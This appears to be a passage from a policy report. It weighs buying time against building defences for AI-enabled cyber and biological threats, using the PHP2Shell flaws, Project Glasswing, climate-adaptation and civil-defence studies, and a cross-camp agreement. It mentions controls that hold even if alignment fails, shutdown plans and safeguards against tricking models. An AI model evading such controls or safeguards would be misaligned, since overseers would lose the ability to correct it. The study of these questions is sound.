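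### How long the lead lasts

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, but they didn't measure the gap. A single figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because an open-weight model might match a closed one at writing code and still be much worse at planning a long attack. The gap could then be three months for one danger and two years for another.

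Defenders can lose their lead even without open-weight models. A thief might steal a closed model, users might get around its safeguards, or another company might release a similar model to the public. A company that holds a model back gains time only until a less scrupulous company catches up.

People who expect AI to start improving itself have a further reason to doubt that defenders will have enough time. A lag of a few months in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030 if models improve much faster by then, because a hospital will still take about as long to replace its old computers. So the forecasts the two sides disagree about affect this question too, although less directly than they affect estimates of extinction risk.

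### Finding a flaw is only the first step

There is a good argument that automated flaw-finding favours defenders. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect millions of users. If the company searches first, an attacker who later gets the same tool will find fewer flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this is roughly what happened with fuzzers.

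But the argument is mostly about finding flaws. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Users who haven't installed the repair are then in more danger than before.

A flaw in cPanel, software that web hosting companies use to manage their customers' sites, shows how little time defenders can have. On 28 April 2026 cPanel warned hosting companies that outsiders could get in without logging in, and it released a fix about four and a half hours later. Hosting companies then had less than a day to install the fix before working attack code became public, 27 hours after the first warning, according to field notes by rfxn. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, reports in *The cPanel Situation Is…* that several groups appeared to be using the flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure, and that the number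 of hosts it classed as malicious roughly doubled in a day.

Defenders would win a race like that only if most users installed fixes within hours. Finding the flaw first helps a software company little if its customers take a month to install the fix.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to let them search important software before attackers had anything comparable.

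Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that defenders were now limited by how quickly people could verify flaws, report them to the software's maintainers and fix them, rather than by how quickly they could find them.

Anyone can use and modify open-source software, and volunteers often maintain it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had by the same date told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and they had confirmed repairs for 97, or about 6%. That figure probably makes the effort look worse than it was, because some maintainers had known about the flaws for only a few weeks and the partners could repair flaws in their own products without telling outsiders. Still, the model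 had found flaws much faster than people could deal with them.

Anthropic responded by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company also planned to move its support steadily from finding flaws towards disclosing them, repairing them and getting the repairs into use. It acknowledged that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattacks. A few hundred partners can help protect them by repairing software that many of them use, but can't install the repairs for them.

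### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best test so far came from PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let someone without an account take over a web server. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left half-finished data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. In the second, an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

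PHP's developers had a warning two years before the emergency. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else after an outside audit. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team worked by consensus, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure".

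Researchers using AI made the danger clear. The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later, the same day that OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. The foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it made the repair its top priority only after the August reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the first report |
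|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory problem | 0 |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws | 67 |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases repairs for both flaws | 71 |
| 26 October | Still no publicly known break-in at a real target | 76 |

The plan was to give the repair to the largest web hosts first and publish it on 22 October. Two days before that date, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It says that Chainguard, a company that had received the repair in advance, published it early, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting.

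Some attackers had started even sooner. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. The early attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found them, the defenders' lead was almost gone by the time the defenders used it.

Many organisations went offline before they knew whether the attacks would work. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Japanese banks went offline too. These precautions kept out ordinary users as well as attackers.

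By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) The security company Palo Alto Networks linked one attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

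SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers. Karimi had deliberately set up the decoys to make the attack easier, so the break-ins show that the flaws were real but not that attackers could exploit them everywhere. The head of another firm, Trail of Bits, described a more reliable attack that the firm had kept private and that worked on standard configurations.

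### Skill and luck

Researchers working on defense demonstrated the attack before any known criminal use, PHP's developers worked through weekends on the fix, and the biggest hosts received it before the public did. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks this coordination probably prevented many break-ins.

Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, which seems right. If someone had published a reliable attack a day or so after the repair, as happened with cPanel, millions of sites would have been vulnerable. The PHP case supports the view that defenders can win when they find a flaw first, but it doesn't show how often they will win when the flaw is easier to exploit.

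The absence of reported break-ins is also limited evidence that none occurred, because an intruder who wants to steal data quietly has no reason to reveal the break-in, and a small company may never look for one. On 26 October attempts were still increasing, and a single laboratory in Delft recorded more than 5,100 in the busiest hour.

The October repairs did not end the danger either. Another PHP flaw became public two days after them and was still unrepaired on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further flaw that reopened the same line of attack. A defender who installed the first repair at once still had more to do a month later.

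### Who is still exposed

Organisations running software that nobody maintains are in the most danger. PHP's developers repaired only versions 8.2 and later. According to *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the scanning firm Modat, about 79% of internet-facing PHP services whose version was visible ran an older, unsupported one on the day before the release. Many servers hide their version, so the true share could be quite different. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be repaired.

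Many websites were running outdated software long before October. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that only about 30% of an earlier sample of more than 316,500 sites built with the publishing software WordPress ran a current PHP release. The most common version in the sample had stopped receiving support in November 2022. Six more months of lead time would not help the owner of such a site unless someone also persuaded or paid the owner to upgrade.

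Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because they are poorly defended. Many of them need someone to keep a list of their software, install updates and replace what is too old to update, which doesn't require access to a model like Mythos. Wider access to powerful AI might help with that work, but so would money and staff.

The people who write fixes are also short of help. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and also handled over 100 reports that repeated earlier ones, described no real flaw or couldn't be reproduced. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker notes that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

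### Biological weapons

Defenders can't send out a software update after a biological attack begins, but they can try to stop the attacker earlier, because making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen these obstacles now, whether or not the attacker uses AI. They suggest asking trusted experts to test the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

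The main evidence on how much such measures might help comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
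|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Together, the two measures remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in this scenario. The superforecasters broadly agreed with the experts about how new AI abilities would raise the risk, and also expected safeguards to reduce it substantially. This is encouraging for people looking for common ground, though the medians don't show how much individuals within each group disagreed.

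The safeguards on AI models included protection against users who try to trick a model into helping, and a requirement to keep the best models' weights closed, which is a form of nonproliferation. Someone who opposes restrictions on open-weight models therefore can't cite the 0.4% as the risk that would remain with screening alone.

The 0.4% doesn't show how much each measure contributes. AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in the scenario, and the two measures together reduce that to 0.1. Suppose screening stops 85% of the added risk and the model safeguards stop 30% of what is left. Total risk is then about 0.4%, and it would be about 0.44% with screening alone. If screening instead stopped 30% and the safeguards stopped 85% of the rest, total risk would still be about 0.4%, but it would be about 0.97% with screening alone. Without restricting models, a government could do almost as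 well in the first case but would lose most of the benefit in the second.

These answers are forecasts of how well the measures would work, since nobody has measured it. Most of the same participants badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, expecting it to take until after 2030 for AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Anyone planning around their forecast would have expected at least five more years to prepare.

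But high test scores don't mean that beginners can make a virus. In the Active Site trial, which used 2025 AI models, only about one in twenty novices with chatbots completed the core tasks. That is far from the scenario in which half of non-experts can synthesise influenza, so some lead time may remain even though one expected warning sign has already appeared. The trial tested beginners, so it is weaker evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

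DNA-order screening is a good use of that time because it doesn't depend on which model the attacker used. But an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. If suppliers that handle a hypothetical 95% of orders screen them, a careless attacker will probably get caught, but a patient one can use the suppliers that handle the other 5%. This is why the study asked about a legal requirement in major economies instead of voluntary screening by responsible companies.

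### Buying time and using it

Restricting access and strengthening defences make each other more useful here, though they are often presented as rival policies. Suppose a restricted model finds 20,000 flaws and maintainers repair 1,000 a month (all numbers in this example are invented). If attackers get a similar model after six months, maintainers will have repaired 6,000. Two more months of restricted access would allow another 2,000 repairs.

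If the government pays for enough extra staff to double the rate, maintainers repair 12,000 flaws in six months and another 4,000 in the two extra months. Paying for repairs therefore doubles the value of restricting access, and without any repairs the extra time would be worthless. In the earlier hospital example, by contrast, buying one measure made the other less valuable.

The same reasoning applies to biology. Safeguards on closed models may lose much of their value once an open-weight model can give the same help, so a government that relies on them has to draft its screening law and get screening in place before then.

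Restricting access to a model also hinders defenders, because organisations without access can't use it to test their own systems. This could be a serious loss for a bank that writes its own software, but a village school that runs its website on PHP mainly needs other people to find the flaws in PHP and its web host to install the fixes.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument. They think voluntary testing before release could favour defence by giving defenders more time, and their general objection to nonproliferation applies mainly to restrictions that last for years. People who fear a catastrophe can support a short restriction to gain time, while others can support it as an ordinary way of handling software flaws, like the advance notice PHP gave to web hosts.

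A worried person and a sceptic may still disagree about when to end a temporary measure. The worried person might want to wait until most hospitals were safe, while the sceptic might want a fixed date so that the measure didn't become permanent. Both could agree to end it once hospitals had made enough progress, but someone would have to measure that progress.

### What to measure

For software, the most useful comparison is between how long it takes to protect nearly all exposed systems and how long attackers take to develop a reliable attack. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* already follows repairs by country, network and PHP version, and is updated hourly. Adding the type of organisation would show whether hospitals and schools are keeping up. The count should include systems that can't get a repair, because leaving them out would make progress look much faster than it is.

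If defenders repaired, replaced or disconnected 90% of exposed systems before a reliable attack appeared, for most serious flaws over a year or two, that would be good evidence that they had enough time. If attackers usually had a reliable method within a day, as with cPanel, and half the systems were still exposed months later, the case for holding back the most capable models would be much stronger. The type of system still exposed would also matter, since one hospital is more important than a thousand abandoned blogs.

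Researchers could also measure the lead directly. They could test in a secure laboratory whether each new open-weight model can find unpublished flaws that a restricted model has already found. The time until an open-weight model found half of them would be the lead for that kind of hacking. Project Glasswing's backlog would supply plenty of flaws.

To test the screening of DNA orders, a government could hire a team to place disguised orders with every supplier it could find, at home and abroad, using harmless sequences that ought to trigger a check. The team should split some orders between suppliers, as a careful attacker might. The main aim would be to learn whether a determined amateur could still find a company willing to fill a suspicious order, even if 99% of orders were screened. If the team repeatedly failed to get one filled, sceptics of model restrictions would have much better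 evidence that screening could provide most of the protection needed. If it succeeded within a week, relying on screening alone would be reckless.

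## Does preparing for failure weaken prevention? Evidence from climate policy and civil defence

A government with good evidence that DNA screening works might relax its controls on AI models, which would be reasonable if screening provides most of the protection. The worry is that governments and companies will also relax when their defences are poor, simply because having a plan makes disaster look manageable.

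Preparing for failure could weaken prevention in three ways. First, people who feel protected may take more risks. Psychologists call this *risk compensation*, and economists call it *moral hazard* when someone else would bear the losses. Second, backups and alignment research may compete for a fixed budget. Third, voters and ministers may feel less urgency. These can happen separately. For example, AI companies could become more reckless even if a government doubled its spending on both preparation and prevention.

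### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

If a measure cuts the severity of a loss by a fraction s, it still reduces the expected loss unless the probability rises by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − s). Backups that halve the damage from a break-in leave a hospital better off unless the hospital becomes so careless that break-ins are twice as likely. A measure that cuts the damage by only 10% loses its whole benefit if the probability rises by about 11%, for example from 10% to 11.1%. (Numbers in this section without a named source are invented.)

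The hospital has good reason to stay careful because it suffers if someone breaks in, but an AI company may have no such reason. If the government pays to protect hospitals, a company that isn't liable for the damage might release a risky model sooner and leave the hospitals with whatever harm the defences don't stop.

Extinction is the hardest case because s is zero, so any rise in its probability is a pure loss. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny rise could cancel the benefit of better defences against smaller disasters. Someone with a high forecast therefore has reason to be wary of even a good resilience programme. But the same objection applies to anything that makes AI seem safer, including alignment research.

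### Support for climate adaptation among sceptics

Climate policy offers the closest measured parallel. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is prevention, while adaptation, such as building flood walls, limits the damage. (Climate researchers call emission cuts "mitigation", though in other fields that word often means reducing damage.)

In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to oppose action on climate change. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026) reports two experiments in which Democrats preferred emission cuts, but Republicans supported adaptation more than emission cuts, especially when the questions described adaptation as a response to extreme weather.

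The difference among Republicans was small. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025), a draft covering the first experiment, reports results for 1,516 Republicans surveyed in December 2024. Half answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, and the other half answered the same questions with added words attributing the weather to human-caused climate change. Both groups then answered questions about emission cuts. The table shows average support for government policies on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

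| How the questions described adaptation | Adaptation | Emission cuts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response to extreme weather | 4.59 | 4.18 | 0.41 |
| A response to extreme weather caused by climate change | 4.23 | 4.17 | 0.06 |

The difference in the first row is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the one in the second is small enough to be due to chance. Strong Republicans preferred adaptation more strongly (by 0.53 points in the extreme-weather group) than those who identified weakly with the party (0.12 points). When asked what they would do themselves, Republicans said they were more likely to cut emissions than to adapt, perhaps because energy-saving light bulbs save money, unlike adaptation measures such as sandbags.

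This comparison is fairer than most because Bayes and colleagues compared regulation with regulation, tax credits with tax credits and research with research. Most of adaptation's advantage disappeared when its description also mentioned climate change. So Republicans may have been reacting more to the words "climate change" than to the difference between preventing harm and limiting it.

Europeans also support specific adaptation policies slightly more than specific emission cuts, according to *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 27,910 responses from nine countries. Support for adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought it would work, while support for emission cuts depended mostly on how much people noticed the costs and how politicised the policies were.

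If AI is similar, sceptics might back software patching as ordinary cybersecurity while rejecting the same patching as protection against a rogue superintelligence. But the climate results only weakly support the stronger claim that people with different forecasts accept damage limitation more widely than prevention. Republicans preferred adaptation by a small margin, while Democrats preferred prevention. Party is also only a rough stand-in for a risk forecast, and AI forecasts may not follow party lines in the same way.

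Bayes and colleagues point out that the more popular wording, which presents adaptation as a response to extreme weather, could bring Republicans into a coalition but also draw attention away from the long-term effects of climate change. Likewise, a campaign that presented AI resilience purely as protection against hackers might win over sceptics without building any support for work on extinction risk.

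### Whether learning about adaptation reduces support for emission cuts

Experiments have mostly failed to find risk compensation in people's opinions on climate policy. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to either improve efficiency, reduce emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version considered climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not replicate this result, but neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for emission cuts.

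One explanation for a positive effect is *risk salience*. Hearing how to cope with a danger can make it seem more real, so people become keener to prevent it.

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, tested this with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a 90-second video about using cover crops, which protect the soil between main crops, to make their own farms more resilient. Others watched a video about using cover crops to reduce emissions, and a control group watched nothing. The researchers then asked all of them whether they supported a national agreement to cut farming emissions. Among the 369 who answered, 75% of those who saw the resilience video supported it, compared with 66% of those who saw the emissions video and 54% of the control group.

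Only the gap between the adaptation video and the control group was statistically significant, at 0.45 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The adaptation video also made farmers more concerned about the local effects of climate change, which fits the salience explanation. But it mostly strengthened the views of farmers who already favoured the policy and didn't persuade strong opponents.

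Neither video changed what the farmers did. Nearly half said they intended to apply for a cover crop subsidy that year, but only about 16% applied, with almost no difference between the groups.

Other experiments also found mixed or mildly positive effects. Byfuglien and colleagues cite five experiments by Urban and colleagues in four countries. In two of the experiments, first thinking about adaptation improved people's attitudes to emission cuts. Byfuglien and colleagues also cite work by Evans and colleagues in which answering questions about adapting to sea-level rise made people more willing to cut their own emissions.

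This evidence is moderately reassuring about public opinion on AI. A leaflet on coping with a long power cut probably wouldn't make readers oppose alignment research, and might make them more worried. But it is much weaker evidence about the people who control the danger. The experiments measured opinions shortly after a brief message, whereas an AI company decides over years, under pressure from competitors, how much risk to take.

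Adaptation also rarely looks like a complete solution to climate change, because a flood wall obviously doesn't stop a drought. A plan to switch off a dangerous AI system might look like a complete solution even if it would fail against the most dangerous systems. So AI preparations may reassure people more than the climate experiments suggest.

### Competition for money and attention

Climate research does find a trade-off when people have to divide a fixed sum. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) asked 2,182 people in Germany to split €10 between real projects to limit climate change and real projects to help Germany adapt. Some participants first read about near-term risks to Germany, and others read about long-term risks to the world. People who saw greater near-term national risk gave more to adaptation, and people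 who saw greater long-term global risk gave more to emission cuts. Older participants accounted for the first result and younger ones for the second.

The experiment's budget was fixed, so more money for one meant less for the other, and the results can't show what people would want if the total could grow. They do suggest that the choice of warning matters. Publicity about AI agents breaking into hospitals may persuade a government to buy backups with money it would otherwise have spent on alignment. People who use small incidents to argue for a pause in AI development might instead persuade governments to improve firewalls.

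Heckenhahn and colleagues also describe how a country keeps most of the benefit of its own flood defences but shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the whole world. The same difference in incentives applies to AI. A country keeps most of the benefit of protecting its own power grid, while slowing down its AI companies would reduce the danger for everyone and impose much of the cost at home. A government that looks only at its own interests would therefore do too little prevention, even if nobody had become complacent.

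People can also turn to damage limitation because they have already lost faith in prevention. Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, found that some Europeans were shifting their attention from climate action to adaptation even though they were no less concerned about climate change. Some were disillusioned with state institutions, a feeling shared by supporters of parties across the political spectrum. Similarly, Founders Pledge favours damage limitation in AI because it thinks competition is making prevention harder. If support for AI resilience grew, pollsters would need to ask people why before anyone could attribute the change to complacency.

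### Cold War shelters

Fallout shelters could limit the damage from a nuclear war, but opponents argued that shelters made war more thinkable. If people believed they could survive, leaders might take more risks and the public might let them. Starting in 1955, pacifists in New York went to jail for refusing to take cover during air-raid drills.

Some supporters of civil defence agreed with its critics about how leaders would react. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn argued that protecting civilians would help the United States stand firm in a crisis, because its threat to fight would be more credible. Supporters and critics disagreed about whether this would deter the Soviet Union or bring war closer.

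Spending on shelters did not obviously take money from prevention, if deterrence counts as prevention. In a televised address on 25 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to increase spending on both. He requested $207 million for civil defence, including finding and stocking shelters, and more than $3 billion in extra money for the armed forces, which were meant in large part to deter an attack.

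The shelters also did not stop governments from agreeing on arms control. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the year before, so the treaty is weak evidence about the effect of shelters. Nobody can tell from the absence of a nuclear war whether shelters made one more or less likely.

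Civil defence could also make people more afraid. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration planned to evacuate American cities in a crisis, and many local governments refused to take part. A Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a journalist that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth. Opponents of the arms race used the remark to show how dangerous the government's thinking had become. The plans seem to have strengthened their case for prevention.

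The effect of shelters on the risk of war depends partly on which country has them. Switzerland began requiring shelters in new buildings in the 1960s and eventually had places for about its whole population. It was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so its shelters could hardly have tempted its leaders to start a nuclear war. Kahn and his opponents were arguing about shelters in a superpower, which might itself start the war it was protecting its people from.

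Most hospitals and schools that prepare for AI failures are in Switzerland's position, because they have no influence over which models companies build. An AI company or a government in a race to build powerful AI is more like a superpower. Preparations are therefore most likely to encourage risk-taking if they reassure the people who decide whether to build or release a dangerous system.

### The doomed climber

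Safety measures might also make the final disaster worse by letting AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk to improve their grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk will help the climber get higher before falling, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may then be fatal.

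Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

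If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt safety measures. Suppose that, without a safety measure, there is a 70% chance that AI first fails while it is weak and kills 100,000 people, and a 30% chance that it first fails once it is strong and kills 100 million. Expected deaths are about 30 million. If the measure prevents many early failures, so that the chances become 40% and 60%, expected deaths rise to about 60 million.

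Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle because they also find the conclusion surprising. They consider three kinds of reply, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism.

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires much more precision than causing damage does. Even if AI's ability to protect people keeps pace on average with its ability to harm them, it will sometimes fall behind, and these lapses will do more damage as AI becomes more powerful.

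"Mitigation" here means limiting damage, like putting a safety net under the climber. It challenges the second premise because, with a net, a higher fall need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that an antiviral drug is worth having against a known virus, provided it doesn't encourage faster development of powerful AI. But they expect damage limitation to face the same obstacles as prevention, and they point out that deaths can't be reversed.

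They add that damage limitation could do harm by making the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years until it happens. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average date is still year five, but the average damage is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. They give no evidence that backups or vaccines would make the timing of failures more spread out like this. They also concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and slow them, and could be a great idea.

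Holists look beyond the first failure. Some think people will learn from it, and others think the benefits of AI will outweigh the disaster. A third group thinks people should prevent smaller disasters even if the final one is coming anyway. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first attack the larger one on the town. But fewer people die overall, so saving the village is clearly right.

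They answer that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. The final disaster isn't certain, and a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. Safety measures could also make the final disaster happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment.

This answer makes the argument depend on what people do after a small disaster. A climber who breaks a leg stops climbing, but companies may keep developing AI after a small disaster. If they do, the large failure may happen anyway, and the safety measure would at least have saved the people who died in the small one. The argument is much stronger if a small disaster would lead to lasting restrictions, as some optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect.

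The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that AI is certain to fail severely at some point. In the example with 30 million and 60 million expected deaths, the safety measure is worth having if it cuts the chance of such a failure ever happening from 100% to below about 50%. Someone who thinks alignment research could do this has no reason to accept the argument's conclusion.

The argument doesn't favour prevention over damage limitation. Chalk is a preventive measure, since it makes a fall less likely at any given height. The objection may even apply more strongly to prevention, because prevention can hide a warning that damage limitation leaves visible. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems and staff restore everything within an hour, people learn about the danger with little harm done. They learn nothing if a safeguard blocks the agent and nobody records the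 attempt. This is a good reason to report near misses as well as successful attacks.

### When the two help each other and when they compete

Prevention can also weaken damage limitation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about nonproliferation, including removing dangerous abilities from models and stopping other developers from adapting models. The objection doesn't apply to most prevention, however. Alignment research takes no tools away from defenders, and a more reliable model may be easier to use for defence.

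Preparation can help prevention if it makes leaders more willing to stop a dangerous system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes this argument for food reserves and backup power. Kahn made a similar argument for shelters, but he wanted leaders to be more willing to risk a war rather than to end an emergency.

A shutdown plan could still encourage risk-taking before an emergency. If ministers believe they can always switch AI off, they may let banks and hospitals depend on it more, until switching it off would be disastrous. Regulators could guard against this by letting essential services hand more work to AI only if regular drills show they can run without it.

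Governments can find extra money more easily than extra time in parliament. If a government pays for hospital security out of its alignment grants, the two compete for funding. A levy on AI companies would let the grants continue, and companies whose products create more danger could pay more. But a resilience law might still delay a law on testing unless both are in the same bill.

Some measures, such as incident reporting and short restrictions on new models, help both to prevent AI failures and to limit their damage. But neither works as prevention if companies treat better defences as permission to release riskier models. A regulator could check for this by recording each time a company loosens its release standards and whether it justified the change by citing stronger defences elsewhere.

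## What people with different forecasts agree on when asked

In July 2025, people from both sides of the argument about AI met for a two-day workshop, hosted by the technology policy centre CSET, to look for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. The participants included Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, and Thomas Larsen of the team behind AI 2027. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also took part, drafted a list of what the two sides agreed on, and members of both sides revised it until it matched their views. They published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

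In the article, Kapoor and colleagues list what both sides already believed, with five points about how AI will develop and six about policy. The list is not a compromise between the two views. Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" is hard to find. If people with very different forecasts agree on limiting damage, that agreement should appear in the policy points.

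### The policy points one by one

The table classifies the policy points under the two loss events used earlier. It splits the point about alignment in two because funding alignment research and refusing to rely on it are different measures.

| What both sides support | Loss event: a dangerous system exists | Loss event: many people are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning current and future AI | Prevention | Prevention |
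| Controls that work even if alignment fails | Consequence-reducing | Prevention |
| No autonomous control of critical systems | Consequence-reducing | Both: harm is less likely, and a faulty system can do less of it |
| Transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection | Both: an audit during training can stop a dangerous system, and a later one helps people respond to it | Mostly prevention |
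| Technical expertise in government | Both | Both |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | Consequence-reducing if defenders use it well | Both if defenders use it well, though wider use also creates new ways to fail |
| Watching for rapid AI progress in secret | Prevention if the government finds out in time | Prevention |

The list has no measures that only limit damage once people are being harmed, such as backups, food reserves or plans for restoring power. The closest thing is a remark that AI may help defenders respond to cyberattacks. The article is good evidence that people with different views of AI can agree on policy, but most of what they agreed on is meant to prevent harm, or both to prevent and to limit it.

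Three of the seven rows (transparency, government expertise and watching for secret progress) are mainly about information. The same audit can lead a company to withhold a model, or show hospitals what to defend against if the company releases it. Information is especially appealing when people disagree, because each side can expect it to prove the other wrong. Transparency rules will help to show that the AI 2027 team was right if AI starts improving itself rapidly, or that Kapoor and Narayanan were right if progress runs into bottlenecks. This works only among people who admit they could be mistaken, since someone who was certain would see little point in a test. Both sides do admit it, and they were working together on ways to tell which future is arriving.

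The two sides agree on less than some of the headings suggest. One heading rules out letting AI make important decisions, but the text under it applies only to current AI. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team says people might later give AI systems important responsibilities, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a human job. Both sides support funding alignment research, but they disagree about whether other controls would keep working as AI becomes superhuman.

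The list leaves out open-weight models, licensing, export controls and a pause, which the two sides would probably have argued about. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, has said that safety doesn't require "extraordinary steps like pausing AI or banning open source AI". All four omissions concern prevention, which gives some support to the strong version of the claim. But the list also leaves out the most drastic ways of limiting damage, such as a plan to cut off a region's electricity. Like a pause, a power cut would restrict people a great deal.

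### A shared forecast that events overtook

Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much like the world of 2025, with most people still having jobs and AI still unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science proved wrong after about a year. In December 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman was discussing what mathematicians should do now that AI had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, and had solved problems of similar stature (Braverman, 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*).

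Most of the policies on the list didn't depend on that prediction. Audits, whistleblower protection and expert civil servants are useful whether or not AI can do research. The argument for keeping AI away from critical systems is that nobody can yet align it reliably, and a system that proves theorems can still be misaligned. The case for watching for secret progress is now stronger, because AI that can do original research seems more likely to be able to improve its successors.

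The exception is wider use of AI, which both sides endorsed while agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI. None of them thought strong AGI was likely before 2029. If it comes sooner, the AI 2027 team would have reason to want less AI in the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework will have failed, or stopped being useful, if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

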